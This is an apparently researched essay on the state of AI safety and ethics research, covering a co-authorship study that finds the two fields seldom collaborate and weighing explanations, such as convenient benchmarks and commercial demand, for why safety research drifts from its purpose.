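Fairness research may have led to less safety research because fairness and safety researchers seldom work together. In the preprint of *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, which they selected using keywords and a language model. Of these papers, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 about both. The 2025 NeurIPS and ICML proceedings were not yet available.

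Roytburg and Miller report that among 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. Within five links, a safety researcher could reach 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the groups depends on very few people.

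The evidence for separation is stronger than the evidence for this dependence. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths, so most of the concentration is a feature of the network and has little to do with safety or ethics. The separation is incomplete, since 51% of these authors had used keywords from both fields. Co-authorship also misses people who read and cite each other's work.

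Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that keep AI ethics and safety researchers apart. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers say that calls for justice are often too general to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller suggest, as one remedy, a shared benchmark that requires a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly at the same time.

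### Why research drifts from its safety purpose

Convenient benchmarks are one likely cause of drift. If so, we would expect many papers to use easy-to-run automatic tests even after critics have pointed out what those tests miss. This happened in research on small pixel changes after 2018, and it is happening with DPO variants. Safety researchers rely heavily on automated metrics and seldom study people. Ren and colleagues describe a similar case in research on blurred and noisy images, where early metrics controlled for general ability but later researchers stopped using them. But mechanistic interpretability grew quickly without an accepted benchmark, so convenience can't be the only cause.

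Ren and colleagues also blame incentives. Researchers may describe capability work as safety to win grants, companies may do so to look responsible, and people may accept a paper as safety research because a well-known safety team wrote it. If such relabelling drove the growth, a growing share of papers would mention safety only in passing, but Silva and Oduro's data suggest that this share shrank. Their second screening kept roughly a quarter of the possible safety papers from 2020 and about four-fifths of those from 2025. This evidence is limited because the screening relied on titles and abstracts, which authors write with the same incentives in mind.

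Commercial demand fits the timing better. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, after chatbots had become major products, and the new work concentrated on attacking and constraining those products. The ten most active companies account for at most about 3% of ETO's safety articles, so companies influenced the research mainly through the systems that outsiders chose to study. Demand didn't always reduce safety relevance. It encouraged preference researchers to measure whether users liked the answers, but it also gave robustness researchers real attackers to defend against.

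The evidence only partly supports the most favourable explanation, that researchers solved the easier problems and moved on. There have been some successes. For example, commercial face-analysis programs made fewer errors after public audits, and models produced less toxic text after safety training. But researchers who had run out of easy problems should have turned in large numbers to deception and control, and few papers at the main conferences deal with either. Models also remain vulnerable to jailbreaks and small pixel changes, despite years of work. Gupta and colleagues counted three papers on machine ethics and safety at the TrustNLP workshop in 2025 and nine in 2026, which is a sign of recent movement, though at a single small venue.

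Convenient benchmarks and commercial demand are therefore the best-supported explanations, and they reinforce each other. A researcher who tests a new DPO variant on MT-Bench uses one company's model to judge how well another model answers users, and the test doesn't require checking for harm.
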